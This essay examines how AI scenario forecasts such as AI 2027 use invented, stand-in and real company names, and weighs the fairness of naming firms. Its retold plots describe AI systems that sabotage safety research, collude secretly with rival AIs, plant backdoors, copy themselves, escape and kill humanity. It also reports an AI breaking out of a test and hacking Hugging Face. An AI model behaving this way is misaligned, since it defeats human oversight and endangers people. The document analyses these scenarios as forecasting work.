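# Invented companies and countries in scenario forecasts of AI

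## Scenario forecasts and the cast of AI 2027

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of how artificial intelligence (AI) might develop, which its authors offer as a serious estimate of the future. Some writers name existing companies, some use a description such as "the leading US lab", and some invent a company or even a country. The best-known scenario forecast, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), combines these methods. Two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, race to build superhuman AI. The countries are real, but their leaders are identified only as the President and the General Secretary.

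### How a scenario differs from other forecasts

A probability forecast spreads belief over many outcomes, for example by giving the percentage chance that a milestone arrives in each coming year. A scenario follows one path through those outcomes. The whole path is unlikely because the chances of its steps multiply. A story of ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of coming true in full. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that their story is one of many possible futures, and they give their probability estimates separately. In a November 2025 note on the web edition of *AI 2027*, they explain that 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

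In *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) suggests reading the forecast as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly. He also reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the original timeline because 2027 was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying.

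Kokotajlo and colleagues make a claim about how likely the events in AI 2027 are, which a novelist using the same plot and dates would not do. "Our goal is predictive accuracy," they write, and they wanted predictions concrete enough for people to judge years later who had been right. The writing style does not distinguish the scenario from a novel, since Alexander joined the team partly to rewrite its material in a more engaging style.

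A tabletop exercise is a facilitated game in which players act as companies or governments through an imagined crisis. The players' choices determine the ending, so the same opening can lead to different results, whereas in a written scenario the writers make every choice. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the AI 2027 scenario, along with comments from more than 100 people.

The events in AI 2027 need actors more than a trend line does. The web edition cites METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, for the finding that the length of coding tasks AI systems can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Anyone can extend this curve without specifying which company will train the next model. But the curve can't show a theft, a leak to a newspaper or a committee vote. Nor can it show a lead, the time by which the most advanced developer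 is ahead of the next, since a lead requires at least two developers. Secrecy also requires an organisation, and for much of the story the best AI system exists only inside one company, while outsiders, including most of the government, are months out of date about what AI can do.

For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 relies heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It describes its forecast for later years as much less grounded, partly because those years are further off and partly because the effects of AI, including faster AI research, start to compound in 2027. The decisions of companies and governments also drive the plot in those later years, so the invented company's conduct matters most in the part of the forecast with the least data behind it.

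### The story

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo wrote it with Scott Alexander; Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard. In a shorter scenario from August 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo had anticipated sweeping controls on AI chip exports.

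The story opens in mid-2025 with AI assistants that impress in demonstrations but often fail in practice. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres in the world and concentrates on AI that can do AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster. China's leaders respond by bringing the country's best researchers into a collective under DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

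Each OpenBrain system then helps build its successor. Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers in March 2027, and Agent-4 outperforms every human at AI research in September. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work, and a whistleblower passes their memo to the *New York Times*. The government puts officials on an Oversight Committee with the company's leadership, and the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

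The two endings split at that vote. In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own goals, Agent-5 gains the trust of the company and the government, and the American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal with each other. The AI that replaces them both kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and brings in outside researchers, who help it build a series of safer models, while the President uses emergency powers to move most of the computing power of five rival companies to OpenBrain. A small committee of executives and officials gains control of superhuman AI and uses it mostly for the good of the world. The authors wrote the race ending first, following the course that seemed most plausible to them, and they recommend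 neither ending.

Five detailed forecasts accompany the story. They cover when AI systems will outperform the best programmers, how fast progress will be after that, how much computing power will be available, what goals advanced AI systems might acquire, and how secure AI companies will be against theft. The first forecast predicts when OpenBrain, the invented company, will develop a superhuman coder, so the name stands in for whichever company is ahead.

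### Who is invented and who is real

| Actor | Status | Part in the story |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | Invented company | Leads the world in AI; has 20% of the world's AI computing power by August 2027 |
| DeepCent | Invented company | Leads China's merged effort with about 10% of that computing power |
| Other US AI companies | No names | Trail OpenBrain, then lobby for rules to slow it down |
| Agent-0 to Agent-5 | Invented AI systems | OpenBrain's successive models; the company completes Agent-5 only in the race ending |
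| Safer-1 to Safer-4 | Invented AI systems | Successors to Agent-4 in the slowdown ending |
| DeepCent-1 and DeepCent-2 | Invented AI systems | DeepCent's own models, of which the second bargains with its American counterpart |
| United States and China | Real states | Spy on each other, arm and negotiate |
| President, Vice President, General Secretary | Real offices, no names | Decide how far to race |

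The narrative contains no named invented person. Even the head of OpenBrain is only "the CEO".

AI 2027 includes many real companies, but in supporting roles. Nvidia and OpenBrain are among the firms that lead the stock market up in 2026. Microsoft, Google and Amazon lead the spending on data centres. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027. No real AI developer trains any of the story's dangerous systems. The real developers appear mostly in the preface and the notes, and mostly for things they had done before April 2025: OpenAI for the price of a subscription, Anthropic for the written constitution it gives its models, and DeepSeek for releasing its R1 model a month after OpenAI's o1.

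AI 2027 also names real people. The preface quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the notes cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a harmless joke, the investor Peter Thiel finally gets his flying car in 2029.

A few references connect real people much more closely to the imagined wrongdoing. When the fictional President chooses to crush China rather than make a deal, a note traces his slogan to the investor Marc Andreessen. Where executives and officials privately imagine taking over the world, another note points to emails from the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, in which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever worried about an "AGI dictatorship". AI 2027 cites the emails as evidence that people in the industry have long discussed the danger. In the web edition, OpenBrain's plan for making its models safe follows a 2023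 "playbook" by Jan Leike and Sutskever, who were then leading that work at OpenAI. The invented name avoids attributing the imagined acts to any real company, but the notes lead to real people, several of them from OpenAI, the company whose name is most like OpenBrain's.

### The stated reason

*AI 2027* explains in a parenthesis in its chapter on late 2025 that it describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, to "avoid singling out any one existing company". A note on DeepCent gives the same reason and adds that DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others all have strong AGI projects. Neither Alexander's introduction nor the note with which Kokotajlo presented *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum expands on this, and no fuller explanation from the team has come to light.

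The reason given is too brief to show what "singling out" a company means. It could mean accusing the company of recklessness that its rivals might equally have shown, or predicting that it will win the race, when the authors had no firm view on which company would. The note on DeepCent fits the second meaning slightly better because it emphasizes the number of strong candidates. Either meaning would also explain why TSMC and Nvidia keep their names. They have the same roles in the story that they already had in 2025, so the authors did not have to choose among close rivals, and making chips brings little blame.

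AI 2027 predicts that one company will clearly lead the industry, but calls it OpenBrain to avoid saying which real company that will be. It places the other companies 3–9 months behind, and the story stays consistent with this. In July 2027 the trailing US companies release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January, a gap of about six months. By August OpenBrain's AI systems are multiplying its pace of algorithmic progress by 25, so a six-month lag represents far more progress than it would have in 2025. DeepCent, helped by the stolen weights, is only two months behind, so OpenBrain's leaders fear that a pause would hand the lead to China.

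OpenBrain's lead is an assumption that can change while the invented name stays the same. In a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong invented competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind it going into 2027. The group made the change because several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

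OpenBrain is fictional, but it is meant to inform readers about real companies. When its researchers catch Agent-4 scheming, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that they are unsure how much effort the leading AI company will put into looking for such behaviour. "Our fictional OpenBrain represents our best guess," they write, though the true level of effort could easily be much higher or lower. In their summary of AI 2027, they relate the theft of Agent-2 to real companies, claiming that no US AI project is on track to be secure by 2027 against states that try to steal its models. In his note on the forum, Kokotajlo hoped the story would "rhyme with reality" closely enough to help people prepare.

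That hope depends on readers being able to apply what OpenBrain does to real companies, but AI 2027 invented OpenBrain to keep any one of those companies from standing out. Three aims therefore bear on the choice of names, and they sometimes conflict. Fairness requires that no real organisation be blamed or credited for imagined acts without evidence that it, rather than a rival, would commit them. Credibility requires that readers take the story as a serious claim about the real world. Usefulness requires that people who plan for AI, or who later score the forecast, can tell which real organisations and events it is about.

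## Real names, role labels, stand-ins and composites

AI 2027 uses Nvidia's real name, invents a company called OpenBrain, and leaves the American companies that trail OpenBrain unnamed. Because one scenario can mix approaches like this, a classification works better for single actors than for whole scenarios. The options differ mainly in how easily a reader can tell which real organisation, if any, the writer has in mind.

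### From no actors to real companies

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, used almost no actors in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay about two gradual ways people could lose control of AI. In one, AI makes society ever better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or the number of reported crimes, while people become less able to get what they really care about. In the other, training happens to produce AI systems that seek influence, and many of them eventually fail together. Companies and regulators appear only as general groups, and no event has a date. This suits Christiano's argument that ordinary incentives could cause a disaster without anyone making a spectacular mistake.

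A role label describes an actor instead of naming it. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, uses many. "One Member State" of the European Union pulls ahead of the others in AI, and three unnamed American companies are roughly level, with two more close behind. Role labels become clumsy once an actor has a lot to do. In CFG's scenario about diplomacy, "the most safety-conscious of the three leading American developers" publishes worrying research in 2026. By 2029 a company of the same description, now named EthosAI, has to announce that it can't release its newest model safely and call on two governments to ban such models.

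A composite has its own name and features of several real organisations. In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, the dangerous AI comes out of an experiment by a researcher at MoogleBook. The name combines Google and Facebook, so readers know the company is a technology giant but have no reason to identify it with a particular one.

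A stand-in also has an invented name, but readers can match it to one real organisation. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) about a company called OpenEye, a name that sounds much like OpenAI. Its models, U2 and U3, are named in the pattern of OpenAI's o1 and o3.

Some scenarios call real companies by their own names. In Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all own large models trained on images as well as text by 2022. The Citrini scenario, a 2026 story about an economic crisis caused by AI, also names real firms.

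Several well-known invented companies can fairly be called placeholders, because they have too few features to be composites or stand-ins. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked readers to imagine that a company called Magma trains a model called Alex. Readers learn little about Magma except that it wants to make a capable, well-behaved product and uses the training methods of its day. Cotra's argument is about what those methods would do to Alex, so giving Magma a history or a chief executive would only distract from it.

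The physicist Max Tegmark opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a longer story of this kind. The Omega Team, a secretive group inside a larger company, builds an AI called Prometheus, earns its first money from online piecework on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and moves on to films and then politics. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe a company called Galvanic whose AI, Sable, escapes and eventually kills everyone. They are confident about the ending but not the route, and they offer the story as one illustration of how it could happen, so their argument doesn't depend on which company Galvanic resembles.

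### A test with two questions

You can classify most actors by asking whether the text uses a real name and, if not, whether a reader who follows AI news at the time of publication would match the actor to one organisation. An invented actor that such readers match to one organisation is a stand-in, and one that reminds them of several is a composite.

| Scenario | Actor | Real name? | Match to one organisation? | Kind |
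|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Omega Team | No | No | Placeholder |
| Gwern Branwen | MoogleBook | No | No, it suggests several | Composite |
| Cotra | Magma | No | No | Placeholder |
| Clymer | OpenEye | No | Yes, OpenAI | Stand-in |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Galvanic | No | No | Placeholder |
| AI 2027 | Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Real name |
| AI 2027 | OpenBrain | No | Readers differ | Composite or stand-in |
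| CFG | OmniAI | No | Probably Meta | Stand-in |
| CFG | "the top AI chipmaker" | No | Yes, Nvidia | Role label |

The question about real names applies only to those who act in a scenario. Gwern Branwen's AI comes to think of itself as Clippy, and the story's title plays on the catchphrase of Clippy, the paperclip-shaped assistant in Microsoft Office, but the story isn't about Microsoft. Likewise, Mechanical Turk is only where Prometheus finds work.

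The question about matching matters even for role labels (see the bottom row of the table), because a role label hides an organisation only if several organisations could plausibly fill the role. In one of CFG's endings, a breakthrough sends shares of "the top AI chipmaker" up 20%. Nvidia held that position so clearly in 2025 that the label identifies it about as well as its name would. "The leading US lab" is much vaguer, because people disagree about who leads.

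When a scenario is read matters for the same reason. Readers match an invented actor to a real one using what they know at the time, so a stand-in may become harder to recognise if the real company loses its distinguishing feature or a rival acquires it. The test's result applies to a particular readership at a particular time, whatever the author intended.

### OpenBrain and other names that echo real ones

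The name OpenBrain combines the first half of OpenAI with the second half of Google Brain, a research group that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023. DeepCent combines DeepSeek and Tencent in the same way. Judging by their names alone, both companies are composites, which fits with Kokotajlo and colleagues not wanting to single out an existing company. DeepCent becomes even more of a composite in the plot, when China's leaders gather researchers from across the country's industry under it.

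Some readers match the invented companies to single real ones anyway. The critic SE Gyges, whose objections are published with a commenter's replies in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, thinks the story "definitely invites being read as being about OpenAI and DeepSeek, specifically". Gyges's reason is that the intended audience includes politicians, such as US Vice President JD Vance, who don't follow the industry closely. Vance did read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A specialist might notice the reference to Google in the name OpenBrain, but a reader who knows less about the industry will probably see "Open" and think of OpenAI.

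This affects how people understand the plot. Gyges reads the scenario mainly as a variation on an OpenAI business plan, so when the President transfers rivals' computing power to OpenBrain in the slowdown ending, the government seems to be eliminating OpenAI's competitors. The commenter, who signs as S.K., treats OpenBrain as a character in a story and adds that researchers from the other projects would probably join it. S.K. presents this as a detail of how a national AI project might work, but on Gyges's reading it makes the deal even better for OpenAI.

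Gyges is a single, critical reader, so the reading could be unusual. But the objection shows that OpenBrain isn't simply a composite. It was built from several companies, but at least some readers take it as a stand-in. OpenEye is an easier case because its name points only to OpenAI.

The names of CFG's companies, FrontierAI, OmniAI, NimbusAI and EthosAI, are much less revealing, but CFG's descriptions narrow the possibilities. OmniAI is "the leading American open-weight AI company", meaning that it lets anyone download its trained models. In early 2025, when CFG was finishing the scenarios, that description fitted Meta, which makes the Llama models, better than any other company. NimbusAI is Europe's leading AI firm, which suggests Mistral in France. EthosAI is the most safety-conscious American developer, which is how Anthropic presents itself. Only FrontierAI is hard to place, because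 CFG says little about it except that it leads, which could be true of several companies.

OpenEye and OmniAI are therefore both stand-ins, though readers can recognise OpenEye from its name and OmniAI from its business. A writer who wants to keep readers from identifying the real company has to change its distinctive practices as well as its name. That can damage the scenario, because OmniAI's part of the plot depends on its practice of releasing its models.

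### How CFG arrived at its cast

CFG's companies resemble job descriptions because of how it built its scenarios. CFG began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine, each of which either happens or doesn't, giving 512 possible combinations. The team removed combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers, and grouped the rest into about ten typical futures. From August 2024 to April 2025, it revised the work with outside experts and exchanged informal feedback with other scenario projects, including AI 2027.

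None of the nine factors is about a particular company. One is whether there is a "clear front-runner", meaning a private company, government project or international consortium at least a year ahead of its competitors. Another is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. CFG needed someone to fill these positions in its stories, and the name FrontierAI is more or less an adaptation of "front-runner".

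These definitions also show how much an invented leader can vary between scenarios. OpenBrain dominates AI 2027, but its rivals are less than a year behind, so it would not be a clear front-runner under CFG's rule. CFG wanted to know whether the leader would have time to spare for safety research.

CFG uses the same invented companies in different futures. In one scenario, FrontierAI bets on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the result is disappointing, and an offhand remark by FrontierAI's chief executive about an "AI winter" sends AI stocks down. In the other, the run succeeds. OmniAI matches the breakthrough four months later and releases a model with protections against malicious modification, but a research collective breaks them by December 2027.

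The same two companies return in a scenario about corporate power. FrontierAI now has a popular AI assistant, while OmniAI's new model disappoints and investors push the company to stop giving away its best work. In the diplomacy scenario, FrontierAI releases an assistant called Nova, which has secretly left itself a way into the company's systems. Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly from phishing and theft, before FrontierAI and the US military's Cyber Command shut it down.

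Repeating the invented names across scenarios helps readers compare what happens to the same leading company when progress stalls or when its safety measures fail. If CFG had used real names, it would have published several incompatible futures for one existing company.

The scenario uses the real names of public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute coordinates international work on AI safety, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, take on new powers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests Nova and conditionally approves its release before Nova escapes. A real organisation is therefore one of those that fail to prevent a fictional company's mistake, which a classification based only on the scenario's companies would miss.

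### How other writers reused OpenBrain

An author can reuse a company that another author invented. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, borrowed Magma for *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), in which he asks what such a company could do to make its AI safe. He could build on Cotra's scenario without explaining it all again, and there was little for him to contradict because Magma had so few features.

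OpenBrain reappears in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a story the AI Futures Project published on its blog later in 2025. The story begins in July 2027, when the company has hundreds of thousands of AI coders that outperform any human. The chief executive, still unnamed, is frustrated that the government treats AI as a powerful but normal technology. He also worries that officials will panic once they understand it, and might nationalise his company or regulate it out of existence. He wants a good future for humanity, and he likes being in control. This version of OpenBrain is harder to match to OpenAI alone, because it has a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made famous.

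Writers outside the team also used the name. Soon after AI 2027 came out, one reader posted an alternative timeline in which superhuman AI does not arrive this decade. It keeps OpenBrain, DeepCent and most of AI 2027's technical assumptions but changes the politics. A trade war makes OpenBrain's share price crash in 2025, and many of its smaller competitors collapse. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, and TSMC engineers destroy their own factory to keep China from taking it. Without new TSMC chips, AI progress becomes very slow by the end of 2027. The author calls the timeline "semi-plausible" and does not think it the most likely path.

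Because this reply keeps the two companies, readers who know AI 2027 can see that the author accepts its account of the technology and disputes its account of governments and markets. If the companies were new, those readers would have wondered whether the author had also changed the technical starting point. The author adds one company, GoogBook, which makes a hit video game with AI. It is a composite of Google and Facebook, much like MoogleBook, and is mostly a joke.

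The reused name can also mislead, because OpenBrain is not quite the same company each time. In the alternative timeline, it is "basically a monopoly" by early 2026 and can slow down because no one else is close to gathering more computing power. In AI 2027, it leads by some months and is afraid of losing that lead. Anyone who argues about what OpenBrain would do therefore has to say which version they mean.

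### The scenarios of 2026

Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project posted on 11 January 2026, changes OpenBrain's circumstances again. Veld wrote it during MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the project's team helped him refine it. In the first chapter, "A Four-Way Race", OpenBrain competes with two other American companies, its new rivals NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs. Elaris Labs releases Elara-1, an AI agent that works as an extremely reliable personal assistant.

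Veld needed several companies because his subject is competition between their AI systems. Neither newcomer's name resembles that of a leading AI developer, so both appear to be placeholders rather than stand-ins for particular rivals of OpenAI. OpenBrain is harder to classify in this setting because its name now refers to the company in AI 2027 at least as much as to anything in the real world. Veld has to explain at the start that it no longer dominates the American race.

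The AI Futures Project's next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), relies much less on companies. It runs from 2027 to 2040, and the project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Each country inspects the other's data centres so that neither has to trust the other.

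Two accounts of the scenario suggest how it treats developers. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, refers to "the leading US lab", its competitors and the major US labs, and mentions no invented company. Scott Alexander, who rewrote some sections of the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that "existing companies (Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI, etc)" still train the AI systems of the early 2030s. If Hamamoto's wording follows the original, the scenario uses role labels for companies that readers should take to be real. Alexander stresses that his post gives only his own opinions, so the list of names is his interpretation of the plan.

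Role labels suit the plot of Plan A. The plot of AI 2027 depends on a company with secrets and a lead, and Plan A is meant to remove both. It makes almost all AI research public, and Hamamoto reports that dozens of companies in many countries then catch up with the most advanced ones. Axios also lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the proposal's main aims. Governments make the important decisions, so it matters less which company is which.

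The label is also hard to match to one firm. The premise of Veld's scenario is that several companies were close to the lead in early 2026, so "the leading US lab" of 2029 could be any of them.

*AI 2040* also sketches alternatives to its plan, and in some of these a single developer matters again. In Plan C, the United States and China fail to agree on how to verify a deal. The leading American lab reluctantly pauses just before AI can take over all of its research, competitors catch up, and the companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still move faster than China. AI then goes back to building better AI. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* for what happens next, and the leading American lab there is OpenBrain.

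## The argument that naming a company is unfair

Kokotajlo and colleagues said they invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out any existing company. The full argument has four premises.

1. The story needs some company to act badly or recklessly.
2. The evidence does not show which company would do so.
3. Using a real company's name suggests that the evidence does show this.
4. An invented name removes the suggestion.

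Anyone who accepts all four claims should use an invented company. The claim about invented names is the most disputed, because some readers recognised OpenAI in OpenBrain, and one of them thought the portrayal was too favourable.

### How badly the company has to behave

In one ending of AI 2027, almost everyone dies, but much of the conduct that leads there is fairly ordinary. In April 2027, OpenBrain's safety team sees Agent-3 deceive people less often and can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Because its methods seem to work, the company generally puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees. When the team later finds evidence against Agent-4, the executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is only two months behind.

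The career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours retells this moment in a video about AI 2027. The narrator, Aric Floyd, asks viewers what they would do if they sat on the committee. He blames the way competition works when the stakes are so high, not the wickedness of any one country.

Few companies would want their name attached to some of what OpenBrain does in AI 2027. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 from the public on the grounds that the model is dangerous, although it mainly wants to use the model for its own research. Safety researchers had warned for years that AI able to automate AI research could advance faster than people could follow. According to a note in AI 2027, OpenBrain uses this danger as a reason to tell the public less.

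The story therefore needs a reckless company, but most of the recklessness comes from pressures that any company in the lead would feel. This supports using an invented name, since a reader can follow the explanation without knowing which company it is. It also makes a real name a milder accusation than it looks, because the writers would expect much the same from the company's rivals.

The plot of AI 2027 also requires a company to behave well. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds safer models. Using a real company's name would have given that company credit for avoiding a catastrophe, with no better evidence than there was for blaming it.

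### When a company's record justifies its name

A company's past conduct can be a good reason to name it. When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. According to 80,000 Hours, he gave up millions of dollars in equity by refusing. A scenario in which AI companies pressure departing staff to keep quiet could fairly name OpenAI, because it did ask for such promises. But OpenAI backed down after the practice became public that year, so a writer who showed it doing the same thing in 2027 would need a reason to think the practice would return.

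A company's record supports naming it in a scenario if the record is well documented, concerns the same kind of act, still reflects how the company works, and distinguishes it from its rivals. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose that one of four leading companies will hide evidence that its model is dangerous, and that one company's record makes it twice as likely to do this as each of the other three. Its chance of being the culprit is then 40%, so the culprit is probably another company. Naming it would more likely be right than wrong only if it were more than three times as likely as each rival to hide the evidence. It is hard to see what public evidence in April 2025 could have supported such a large difference between the leading developers.

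There was better evidence about which company would lead. In *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*, FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of AI 2027, examines whether a frontier lab, "likely OpenAI", could earn enough to pay for the events in the story. In its analysis, OpenAI's annual recurring revenue grows from about $7 billion in early 2025 to about $100 billion by mid-2027. About 70% of that growth comes from AI agents that do people's jobs, and revenue from these agents has to rise from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion. FutureSearch allows that a competitor could do this instead, but at least one contributor to AI 2027 considered OpenAI the most likely company to fill OpenBrain's role.

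In AI 2027, the leading company has to decide what to do about Agent-4, so a writer who names the company most likely to lead may also portray it as reckless, which is a separate claim. Suppose a writer gives OpenAI a 60% chance of leading and thinks any leader has a 50% chance of gambling on Agent-4. There is then a 30% chance that OpenAI leads and takes the gamble, and a 20% chance that some other leader does. OpenAI would be the most natural single name for the story, but the writer would still think it 70% likely that OpenAI won't do what the story shows.

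Events in 2026 partly test whether anyone could have picked the right company in advance. That year, models from leading developers including OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests. In the best-known case, The Information (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had revealed that, during a cybersecurity test, its AI broke out of the company's systems, accessed the web and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

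If a scenario from early 2025 had shown an OpenAI model doing exactly this, the prediction would have come true, but it would still have misled any reader who concluded that OpenAI's rivals were safer. A writer who relied on reputation might have cast Anthropic as the careful competitor whose models would not do this. The evidence available beforehand did not justify singling out one company for this kind of failure.

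The incidents are weaker evidence about deliberate misconduct. Losing control of a model during a test is different from concealing the loss, and companies may differ more in how honest they are than in how well they contain their models. Known incidents are also a poor guide to honesty, because which incidents become known depends partly on what companies choose to disclose. Writers who always name the company with the most known incidents may be punishing the most open one.

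A scenario written now can name OpenAI as the company whose AI hacked Hugging Face, because that has happened. If the same scenario shows only OpenAI losing control of a much stronger model in 2028, the writer needs evidence that OpenAI is at greater risk than other AI companies, and the Hugging Face incident isn't enough.

### What a real name adds to the story

A writer could use a real name and warn readers that it is only an example. AI 2027 tried something similar with the year in its title, and it didn't work very well. Its first note warned that the median forecasts behind it were later, but it still needed a notice in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings". If readers overlooked a warning about the date, many would probably overlook a warning about the company. Most people who hear about a scenario hear about it second-hand, and whoever retells it can easily leave the warning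 out.

A real name would also have turned some details into claims about the present. In January 2027, the people who know what Agent-2 can do include Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain "for years". AI 2027 came out in April 2025, so some of those spies would have had to be there by about then. Naming OpenAI would therefore have meant alleging that foreign agents already worked there. A note in the scenario says the project has several spies and that many are acting under coercion, for example because they have family in China. If the company had been called OpenAI, some readers might have suspected its real employees with relatives in China.

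Protecting individual employees is a better reason for inventing a company than protecting the company's reputation. Large AI companies can answer their critics, and their leaders chose to build a technology they describe as dangerous. An engineer with parents in Shanghai has much less power to respond. Real names can also cost shareholders money. The share prices of some companies in the Citrini scenario of 2026 fell soon after it appeared.

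### Whether OpenBrain is OpenAI

Gyges, the critic who reads AI 2027 as a story about OpenAI and DeepSeek, argued against the invented name "OpenBrain" in August 2025. Gyges wrote that OpenBrain is a "lightly fictionalized version of OpenAI" and that there is little point in pretending otherwise.

Readers can easily replace the invented name with a real one, even though the invented name was supposed to prevent this. In the story, AI assistants make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026. Gyges offered to bet any amount of money that "OpenAI specifically" would not outpace its competitors by 50% because of its coding assistants. The commenter S.K. pointed out that the figure compares OpenBrain with the same company working without AI assistants, and Gyges admitted that mistake. But Gyges had also turned a forecast about OpenBrain into one about OpenAI.

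The text gives Gyges some support. Kokotajlo and colleagues list "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed the scenario. OpenBrain calls its written rules for its models the Spec, which is OpenAI's term. A note defines OpenBrain's alignment team as whoever is working on the problems that OpenAI's former Superalignment team was trying to solve. The text also uses Anthropic's vocabulary. The people allowed to know about Agent-2 include staff from "Preparedness- or RSP-type teams", a phrase that combines OpenAI's name for its work on catastrophic risks with the initials of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

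*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, also compares the scenario's forecast of $18 billion in annualised revenue with the roughly $20 billion that OpenAI reached. The comparison makes OpenBrain harder to distinguish from OpenAI, but it doesn't prove that they were the same company all along. Checking a forecast of the leading AI company's revenue requires figures from a real company, and OpenAI was the obvious choice.

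S.K. replied to Gyges that the story would make sense as written if OpenBrain were some other company. S.K. also thinks whether the first superintelligence is aligned matters more than who builds it, since any developer could make the mistakes that produce Agent-4. Gyges answered "Maybe", but said parts of the story would look very different with Google in the role, because Google's business works differently.

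S.K. and Gyges can both be right, because S.K. is explaining which companies the story could be about and Gyges is explaining which company readers will think of. The plot might fit several developers equally well and still leave a politician with the impression that it predicts OpenAI's future. Whether the invented name protects anyone depends on the impression readers get.

Other readers did not take OpenBrain to be OpenAI. Floyd's video for 80,000 Hours introduces it as "like a fictional composite of the leading AI companies". *The AI 2027 Scenario*, a January 2026 blog post from The NESS, a society of scientific sceptics, accepts AI 2027's explanation that the invented name was meant to avoid targeting a company. The post finds it highly plausible that companies will rush ahead to beat their competitors. This conclusion is about the whole industry, which is the kind of response an invented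 company could reasonably be meant to encourage.

*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* complains that AI 2027 never establishes why OpenBrain's dominance is inevitable, since small competitors and secretive start-ups often catch up with a market leader. A commenter on the post took the generic name to mean that the authors didn't know which company would lead. On this reading, OpenBrain is dominant by definition, because the story follows whichever company dominates.

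Using the name OpenBrain for whichever company is ahead would only partly answer the charge of favouritism. Some company will always be ahead, so naming the leader doesn't favour anyone. But the claims that the leader will be three to nine months ahead, and that one company will stay in front for two years, are predictions and not part of the definition. They are favourable to any company that readers identify with OpenBrain.

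These reactions show that an invented name removes the suggestion for some readers but not for others. About a million people visited the AI 2027 website in its first few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, and the reactions are too few to show how most of them understood the name.

### Credit the company has not earned

Gyges mainly complains that AI 2027 is too favourable to OpenAI. The company was trying to raise $40 billion in 2025. By Gyges's figures, it had brought in $3.7 billion in 2024, lost about $5 billion, and expected to lose $8 billion more in 2025. Competition kept it from raising prices much, and it couldn't cut its spending on research or data centres without falling behind. Gyges concluded that it would run out of money within five years unless it raised more or its future research proved vastly more profitable than its current products.

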